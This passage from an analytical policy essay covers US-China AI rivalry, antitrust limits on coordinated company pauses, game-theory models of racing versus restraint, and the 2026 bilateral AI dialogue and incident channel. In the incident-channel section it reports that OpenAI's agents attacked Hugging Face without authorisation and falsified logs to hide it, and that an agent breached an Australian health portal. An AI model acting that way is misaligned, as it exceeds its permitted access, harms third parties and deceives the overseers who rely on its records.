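One objection to this example is that the United States could pass the domestic rule without an agreement with China. ChinaTalk reached much the same conclusion based on the size of the American lead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei asked in June 2026 for mandatory American testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. China's experience also offers some support for the objection. Sheehan says China's AI regulations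 are the most extensive and detailed in the world and did not dramatically slow innovation. However, the early regulations mostly controlled what AI could produce and spread online, so they are weak evidence of how a three-month safety test would affect it.

The objection is largely right on economic grounds, at least for short delays. If Congress would pass the rule anyway, a deal adds only the last 2 units. The case for a deal is stronger if fear of China is stopping Congress from passing the rule, or if the delay is long enough for Chinese developers to catch up.

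Companies may also start competing over whatever the rules leave out, much as some arms-control treaties limited one weapon and left countries free to build others. A developer could obey a rule that delays releases by three months and spend that time using the new model internally to build its successor, so research would continue at full speed. A limit on training compute alone would encourage companies to look for methods that need less of it.

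This makes an agreement less effective, but not useless. Testing a model before release still protects the public from it, and if companies have to switch to less productive ways of competing, they will probably progress more slowly. But an agreement meant to slow development also has to cover internal use, which is harder to check than releases.

Developers outside the US and China could also gain. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up. Felstead quotes its conditions for a pause, which include well-resourced developers "in multiple countries" stopping on the same terms. Developers in third countries hardly matter for a three-month delay, because the closest foreign competitors are Chinese and the agreement would cover them. During a pause of several years, a third country could attract researchers and investment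 from both the US and China.

The two governments would then have to bring in other countries, which might resent terms they had no part in writing. China Daily, a state newspaper, made that complaint about Amodei's plan to start with democracies, calling it a club that drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

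### Why companies can't simply agree among themselves

If most of the pressure comes from other American companies, an agreement between them might seem the quickest solution. Several companies say they want one. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI said that week that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those publicly backing Amodei's call for a slower pace.

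Lack of trust is one obstacle. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

A binding contract could provide that confidence, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they usually treat price-fixing and agreements to restrict output as illegal *per se*, which means illegal whatever the justification. A pact to stop developing and releasing products looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

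The risk depends on how companies design the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models once they are notified. They resume work after investigating the problem and meeting agreed safety thresholds. Felstead (2025) assesses four versions of the scheme in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

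| Version | What developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to stop | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to test, notify one another and pause | High |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, whose findings can stop them all | In between |
| Legal requirement | Obeying the law | None |

Voluntary pausing carries little legal risk because Section 1 applies only to agreements, but it does the least to assure a company that its rivals will stop. In his 2026 article, Felstead points out that notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

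Arguing that an agreement is needed for safety may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful, Clubic reports. But even if a company's lawyers expect to win, they have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

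On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the subscribers do not object to each company slowing down on its own. The public evidence of an agreement looks thin, since it consists largely of executives endorsing an essay on the same day, and courts have declined to treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy. Even so, the suit shows how quickly talk of coordination can lead to a lawsuit.

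### Proposals to change the antitrust rules

Amodei has asked the government to mediate talks between developers or waive some antitrust restrictions. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work.

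Officials have been sceptical of antitrust exemptions for AI companies. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption together. He worries that large companies would use both to keep smaller ones out. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet developers with concerns.

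Both men's doubts are easier to answer for some kinds of cooperation than others. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* likens sharing technical warnings to the exchange of cybersecurity information that regulators already accept, and distinguishes it from coordinating release dates or the pace of development. Only that kind of coordination would do much to reduce competitive pressure, and it worries regulators most.

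Felstead's 2025 paper sets out several possible changes to antitrust law. Congress could amend a 1993 law on joint research, under which courts must judge qualifying projects by their effects on competition (the "rule of reason") and damages can be limited to actual losses. That law excludes agreements to restrict the supply of products, so he suggests a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable pauses linked to specific dangers. Congress could also copy its 2015 exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, though this would protect a warning about a dangerous model more clearly than an agreement to stop building one.

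Regulators could act faster by issuing guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them. The Justice Department can also review a company's plan and say whether it expects to challenge the plan. But neither guidance nor a favourable review would prevent lawsuits by customers or state governments.

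Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. A company that pauses because the law requires it isn't conspiring with its competitors, even if they all pause on the same day. An American law that carried out an agreement with China would therefore give each developer confidence that its domestic rivals will wait, and protect all of them from the claim that they had formed a cartel.

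## When does restraint serve each country better than racing?

Restraint serves a country better than racing if losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with losing to its rival, and if the rival is likely to hold back too. Several researchers have built formal models to work out how bad losing control would have to be. In one, a catastrophe need only be moderately worse than defeat, while in another no catastrophe is bad enough to stop the race. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about the rival. The models show what a government would have to believe for restraint to be in its interest, but none can predict what the United States or China will do.

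### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between teams, which could be companies or countries. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first very powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of working as intended and a 40% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

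A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. In equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing its own choice, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

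For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.8 would be overtaken. The other team could win by choosing just under 0.5, which would be worth about 0.5 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth half of 0.8, or 0.4. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The other team would then have to go below 0.3 to win, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. The leader stays ahead, with a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity were 1, the leader would have to cut its safety level to 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70%.

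A larger lead or less enmity therefore makes the leader safer. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the average chance of disaster is 42%. It falls to 23% if enmity halves and rises to 67% if there are five teams instead of two.

Sharing the prize is one way to reduce enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the same model by having every company pledge to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If companies pledge half, and value each dollar donated at 60% of a dollar kept, enmity effectively falls from 1 to 0.625 and the chance of disaster falls from 42% to 28%. Companies that sign before they know who is ahead rarely want to back out once they find out. Countries might find military power harder to share than profits.

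### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know more or less about each other. The table shows their model applied to two teams in two situations. Capability mostly decides who wins when *μ* is high, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when *μ* is low.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with high enmity (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | Chance of disaster with lower enmity but more to gain from cutting corners (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) |
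|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. In the high-enmity case, cutting its safety level from 1 to 0.9 would raise that chance to about 55%. But it would also add a 10% risk of disaster to the races it would have won anyway. This cancels out the gain, so both teams choose full safety.

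A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting corners on safety, because it would rarely win otherwise. If the stronger team also knows how close its rival is, it has to cut corners to stay ahead when the gap is small. In the high-enmity case, the gap is small enough in three races out of four.

More information can also reduce the risk. In the other case, a disaster is less likely when the teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. A leader that can see it is well ahead has room to take more precautions than one that knows only that its own capability is low.

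Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examined the role of information in their 2024 paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Roussel and colleagues cite it in support of two of their own findings, that countries are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level and that restraint is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage. If so, news that a rival is close is more dangerous than news that it is far behind.

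In US-China talks, sharing safety methods and revealing capabilities could therefore have opposite effects. A better safety method lets a country reach the same safety level with less delay. In the high-enmity case, if both teams know each other's capability, halving that delay lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. Revealing capabilities to teams that knew nothing would raise it from 0% to 42%.

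Neither government is that ignorant, since both can test the other's public models. They know less about unreleased models, so officials could share ways of testing for a danger without revealing how their best unreleased model performed. But Armstrong and colleagues note that too much secrecy can interfere with building trust, which the countries would need for any agreement to slow down. Their equilibrium describes teams with no such agreement.

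### When a mutual halt is stable

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a series of payoff tables to argue against racing. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
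| Counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Racing leaves less time for safety research, lawmaking and calming a nuclear crisis, which lowers the payoff when both countries race. The payoff for racing alone is also lower because the winner may need a very large lead to dominate others, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Mutual restraint has a higher payoff because cooperation reduces the other risks and may make war less likely.

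The first change makes a mutual race look worse, but racing still gives each country a higher payoff whatever the other does. After the second change, a country gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if the rival races. Only the last change, which makes mutual restraint better than racing alone, produces an assurance game.

Roussel and colleagues estimate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for restraint to serve each country better than racing. In their model, each of two countries either races to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make development safe. A pause only delays superintelligence, so if both countries pause, one of them still builds it safely.

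A safe win is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, which can be much worse than defeat. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a catastrophe can't be worse than defeat when enmity is 1, because both then have the same value.

Suppose the two countries are level, and each values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and catastrophe at −*C*. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 82% under one of the model's settings, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 once *C* passes about 1.6. So each country prefers a mutual pause to racing alone if it thinks catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

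The general condition for keeping a mutual pause is

*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*) × (1 − exp(−*r*/*σ*)) × *q* − 1

Here *r* is the risk of catastrophe from racing, *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and *σ* is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The example uses *W* = 1, *r* = 0.15, *σ* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5. Lowering *W* to 0.7 roughly halves the threshold, to 0.8. Doubling *σ* has about the same effect because it makes the benefit of racing less certain.

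A country needs a much stronger reason to pause while its rival races. With the same numbers, *C* would have to exceed 8.9. An agreement could help most when *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, where the countries are in an assurance game. Below 1.6, an agreement would also need penalties.

A large lead gives the two countries different incentives. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both pause, it prefers to pause whatever the other country does. But the country behind has little chance of winning without racing, so it will keep to a mutual pause only if *C* is above 3.9. China is probably the country behind, so its view of the danger may matter more than America's. The model doesn't convert a six-month lead into a chance of winning.

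### When the rival will go ahead anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a bleaker result because it starts from a later point, when a race is already under way. In its scenario, two countries are close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it before the other does. If either deploys an unsafe system, both suffer the same catastrophe.

Suppose that AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and a catastrophe would cause each country a loss of 1,000. The first country to deploy gets the whole value of AGI, *V*, if it is safe, so its expected payoff is 0.8*V* − 200 − 10. The country that waits gets none of the value but faces the same risk, so its expected payoff is −200. Because the 200 loss appears in both payoffs, deploying is better than waiting whenever 0.8*V* is more than 10, which means *V* is more than 12.5.

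However, the first country expects to gain from deploying only if *V* is above 262.5. If *V* is between 12.5 and 262.5, it deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the harm from a catastrophe doubles to 2,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 512.5, so the country still deploys at the same values of *V* but expects to be worse off at more of them.

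This result assumes that the rival will deploy the same risky system if the first country waits. If the chance of this is only 50%, waiting has an expected payoff of −100, and the first country deploys only if *V* is above 137.5. If the rival definitely won't deploy, the threshold is 262.5 and the suicide region disappears. These extra cases, a simple extension of Tan's example, show that a credible agreement could make the size of the catastrophe matter again by making the rival less likely to deploy.

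Tan recognises that the starting point matters. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which he contrasts with his own, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. He says that the countries in their model choose whether to race, whereas his are already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't take a position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because no country is bound to race and holding back makes the other less likely to race. They also argued in 2025 that a true race had not started, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI.

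Tan's problem gets worse when a country distrusts its rival's safety work. If a country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, waiting has an expected payoff of −250. It would then deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it, to stop the rival from deploying first. Sharing safety methods could reduce this incentive if each country came to believe the other's system was about as safe as its own.

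Inspecting a rival's progress could slow the race or speed it up. Tan argues that if inspections show the rival is years from deployment, the leader can slow down and work on safety. But if they show one country is about to deploy, the other may rush out an unsafe system first. An agreement to share the prize would weaken the incentive to rush. In Tan's example, though, delaying deployment until it benefited the two countries together would require giving the loser about 49% of the value. Neither government seems likely to promise that much.

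Tan also considers a financial penalty for deploying without safety certification. To work fully, the penalty would have to be twice each country's loss from the catastrophe, an amount he admits nobody could pay. A smaller penalty would still help, especially against disasters that society could survive.

### How bad would a loss of control have to be?

To make the models easier to compare, the table assumes that a safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 and the countries are level. It shows how large *C*, the cost of a catastrophe, would have to be before a self-interested country chose restraint. The first two columns of thresholds use the formulas of Roussel and colleagues. The last uses Tan's payoffs without the cost of deployment, and assumes that the rival will certainly keep the halt.

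| Risk of catastrophe from racing | To keep a mutual pause that delays the prize | To pause while the rival races | To keep a mutual halt that gives up the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 19 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 | 2.3 |

At a 15% risk, a country would accept a temporary pause if *C* were above 1.6, but a permanent halt only if *C* were above 5.7. The threshold for a pause is lower because each country keeps a chance to win the prize later, which a permanent halt would rule out. Governments should therefore find it easier to agree on a pause with a clear way to resume than on an indefinite ban.

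The threshold for pausing alone rises with the risk because, in this model, a country that takes bigger risks also moves faster, so it is more dangerous to wait while a rival takes them. If Tan is right that the rival will go ahead regardless and that waiting doesn't reduce the risk, no value of *C* is high enough to justify pausing alone.

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't choose to halt, so the model has no equivalent threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum combine the likelihood and severity of a catastrophe in their payoffs, so their tables can't give a threshold either. Their condition is only that mutual restraint must be worth more than racing alone.

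The models also differ on whether a serious but survivable accident would encourage restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model, an accident could make governments take a loss of control more seriously and push them past the threshold. Tan expects such warnings to fail because the winner would still take everything. The summer 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that accidents can slow companies briefly, but neither the US nor the Chinese government stopped development in response.

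### Objections to the models

The most obvious objection is that the researchers choose the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that only the order of their numbers matters. That answers complaints about whether a payoff should be 4 or 5, but people disagree about the order itself. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence could permanently dominate the other will still rank racing alone above mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that if AI improved itself fast enough to create such a lead, its makers would also be more likely to lose control of it, and then no country would dominate.

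Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe must be for restraint to serve each country better than racing. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as human extinction. They also assume that a mutual pause eliminates this risk. If a pause only reduced the risk, it would be worth less, and a catastrophe would have to be worse to justify it.

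Another objection is that countries don't make decisions as single actors. Roussel and colleagues accept this, noting that an American president also has to think about the next election, which can favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. They expect more competitors to make a stable pause less likely. Tan says his result would still hold with more players, since all of them would suffer the same catastrophe. Neither reply shows how a government would get its own companies to hold back.

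The two governments may also disagree about the danger, and one sceptical government can prevent a pause that the other wants. Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as an objective fact that both countries share, and leave differing beliefs for later work. Suppose the countries are level and racing carries a 15% risk, but the United States puts *C* at 1 and China puts it at 5. The United States would race even if China paused. China would keep a mutual pause but wouldn't pause alone, so it would race too.

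Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising. They cite opinion polls, open letters, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several governments have founded. This is better evidence about researchers and the public than about the current American government, since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. One benefit they see is that a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence is less likely to start a war to prevent it. But the same government may underestimate the risk of losing control.

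Disagreement about the likelihood of a catastrophe can matter more than disagreement about its cost. Suppose a government thinks racing while the other paused would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, and that a win would carry only a 1% risk of catastrophe. It would keep a mutual pause only if *C* were above about 38, compared with 1.6 if the risk were 15%. Shared safety tests could narrow this disagreement, but they would weaken the case for a pause if they found little danger.

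## What have the two governments agreed, and what do they refuse?

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their leaders had also agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and, according to an American official, other major military decisions. None of these agreements requires a developer to test a model, postpone a release or report an accident, and a company that waits still loses as much to its rivals as before. The incident channel could eventually lead to a requirement that developers report accidents.

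### The talks under Biden

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to a history of the talks from Fudan University in Shanghai. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round before Biden left office.

One problem was a mismatch between the delegations, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Chinese technical ministries took part only in supporting roles. The detailed conversations about risk that Sheehan values need experts on both sides.

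According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole US-China relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. China also used the meeting to protest against American restrictions on its AI industry, which the American experts had not come to negotiate.

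Biden and Xi made a more specific commitment in Peru in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both armed forces remain free to use AI for other parts of nuclear command and control, such as detecting an incoming missile. Some later accounts, including a blog post by AI Prompt Packs, wrongly describe the commitment as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The commitment also doesn't affect when a company releases a model, since companies don't decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

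### The Beijing summit of May 2026

The talks resumed under Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The American account, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm exports and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology. The public commitment to talk therefore came only from China, several days later.

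Few details had emerged by July, when Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, asked what the United States would gain. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, said talks would show where China was going with AI and where it had succeeded and failed. She also mentioned learning about Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This information is a good reason for Washington to keep talking, but it would not necessarily ease the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that learn how close their rivals are can become less careful.

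### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

According to two people briefed on the plans, the two governments were preparing in early September for their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side (Chen (2026), *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, but they discussed trade as well as AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI.

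Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He also said the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other. The negotiators did not discuss American controls on advanced chips, according to a Reuters report relayed in Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026).

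Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments' written accounts covered AI. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two countries agreed to establish a dialogue on artificial intelligence |
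| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | An agreement to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | An agreement to establish a channel for "AI-related incidents" |

The two governments' commitments are nearly identical, and the most visible difference is what they call the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it kept using its own.

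Nothing in the American text suggests a narrower channel than the Chinese text does, and Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. The wording could matter if anyone took it literally, since no accident so far has involved superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

Neither version defines an incident, sets a deadline for governments to report one, or mentions companies. Exchanging views about risks may help officials write better rules later, but it doesn't require any developer to change its plans.

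Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks these results may be close to the most the two governments can currently achieve. VOA reported that he said China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

### The Shenzhen meeting and the missing November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview he described the agreement more loosely, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

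The first version would cover a drone choosing a target. A general could satisfy the second by approving an offensive and leaving the choice of targets to software. VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so there is no official text to show which version the leaders meant.

China's Foreign Ministry gave a vaguer account of the meeting. It said Xi had called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control, and that Trump had called for cooperation. The ministry described no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

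The understanding Bessent described covers many more decisions than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, but the only evidence for it is one official's account. Even if both armies followed it, it would affect only the developers that supply them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions humans must make.

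It is unclear whether the AI dialogue itself met in November. Before the trip, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. He wanted them to share good practices for testing advanced models and to set up the direct warning channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming.

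Neither government appears to have announced a separate round since then, or published anything from one. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

There is no public sign that US and Chinese officials agreed on a testing method or on which incidents to report, the two results most likely to affect companies. A quiet meeting could still have been useful. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had told VOA that the most realistic goal for November was for each country to explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do about them at home.

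### What the incident channel would need

For an incident warning to work, a developer first has to notice that something has gone wrong and tell its own government. Officials then decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Finally, someone in the other capital has to receive the warning, believe it and know what to do next.

The governments have explained almost none of this. In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes reported that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

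#### Reports from developers

Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese developers, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. But a hotline between national governments needs reports to reach Washington, and 15 days is far too long when an AI agent is attacking another country's computers.

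A company under a reporting duty also can't report an accident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. VOA noted that the agents had tried to conceal their actions by falsifying logs.

In a similar attack on a Chinese company, Beijing might learn of the damage a week before Washington knew that an American developer was involved. During that week, Chinese officials could easily mistake an accident for a deliberate American attack. The channel would therefore have to carry questions from the victim's government as well as warnings from the developer's government, and Washington would need a quick way to put those questions to American companies.

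#### A threshold for warnings

The governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Unauthorised access that caused no serious harm might therefore be reported under Triolo's suggestion but not under Chan's.

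| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, an American company | Report | Probably no report |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health portal | No report | Probably no report |
| An American company's agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Report | Report |
| A developer's tests show that its unreleased model could help make a biological weapon | No report | No report |

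The first two incidents happened in 2026, and the others are hypothetical. A low threshold would catch more early warnings, including some from accidents that never crossed a border. It could also produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them carefully. A high threshold would reserve the channel for emergencies, but officials would have little practice using it when one came.

Neither threshold covers the biological-weapon example, because nothing has gone wrong yet. A finding like this might justify delaying a release, so a channel limited to accidents would miss the decisions that competitive pressure affects most.

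Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government will probably find it easier to report an accident than its own attack, since reporting the attack would mean admitting responsibility for it. It could still warn the other government about criminals using AI against both countries.

#### People to send and receive warnings

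Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. The staff would have to judge quickly whether an agent was still active, what it could access and how to stop it. Sisson says the warning should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects the systems that control nuclear weapons.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* presents staffing as part of a larger need for government agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, weigh economic interests against security, and authorise a response. Without such agencies, an endorsement by the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

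A channel between the governments also works only if each answers when the other calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. But Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful during periods of tension, though he says its durability depends on how well the governments protect sensitive information.

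That protection would be difficult to design. To explain how an agent broke out of a test, a developer might have to reveal what an unreleased model can do and where its security is weak. A company that expected its rivals to see those details would have a reason to report as little as possible. The governments could limit a first warning to what the other side needs to protect itself, such as the systems under attack and the agent's methods, and leave out the model's design and test scores.

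Even a channel that worked well would do little to reduce competitive pressure, because a developer that delayed a release would lose just as many customers. It might give developers another reason to be careful, since a company whose agent caused an incident that forced Trump to call Xi would probably face tougher rules afterwards.

### The multilateral bodies

The United States and China also both signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with more than two dozen other governments, at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The declaration recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and said that their developers had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe. It was not binding, so developers faced no penalty for ignoring it.

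The United Nations has since set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN invited all 193 member states to the dialogue's first session in Geneva in the summer of 2026, which was informed by the panel's first report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A scientific panel could help governments agree on how dangerous AI is, which affects whether they think restraint is worthwhile, but it can't order a company to stop training a model.

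China is also building its own group. It has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and a fund to help developing countries develop their AI abilities. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the developing world, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In late September, a foreign reporter in Beijing described the organisation as recently established.

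The partnerships may spread Chinese technical standards and models, but they do not bind the American companies that Chinese developers are trying to catch up with. For now, the organisation's effect on competitive pressure depends on whether the United States would accept its rules, and the Trump administration has rejected global rules of any kind.

### What Washington refuses

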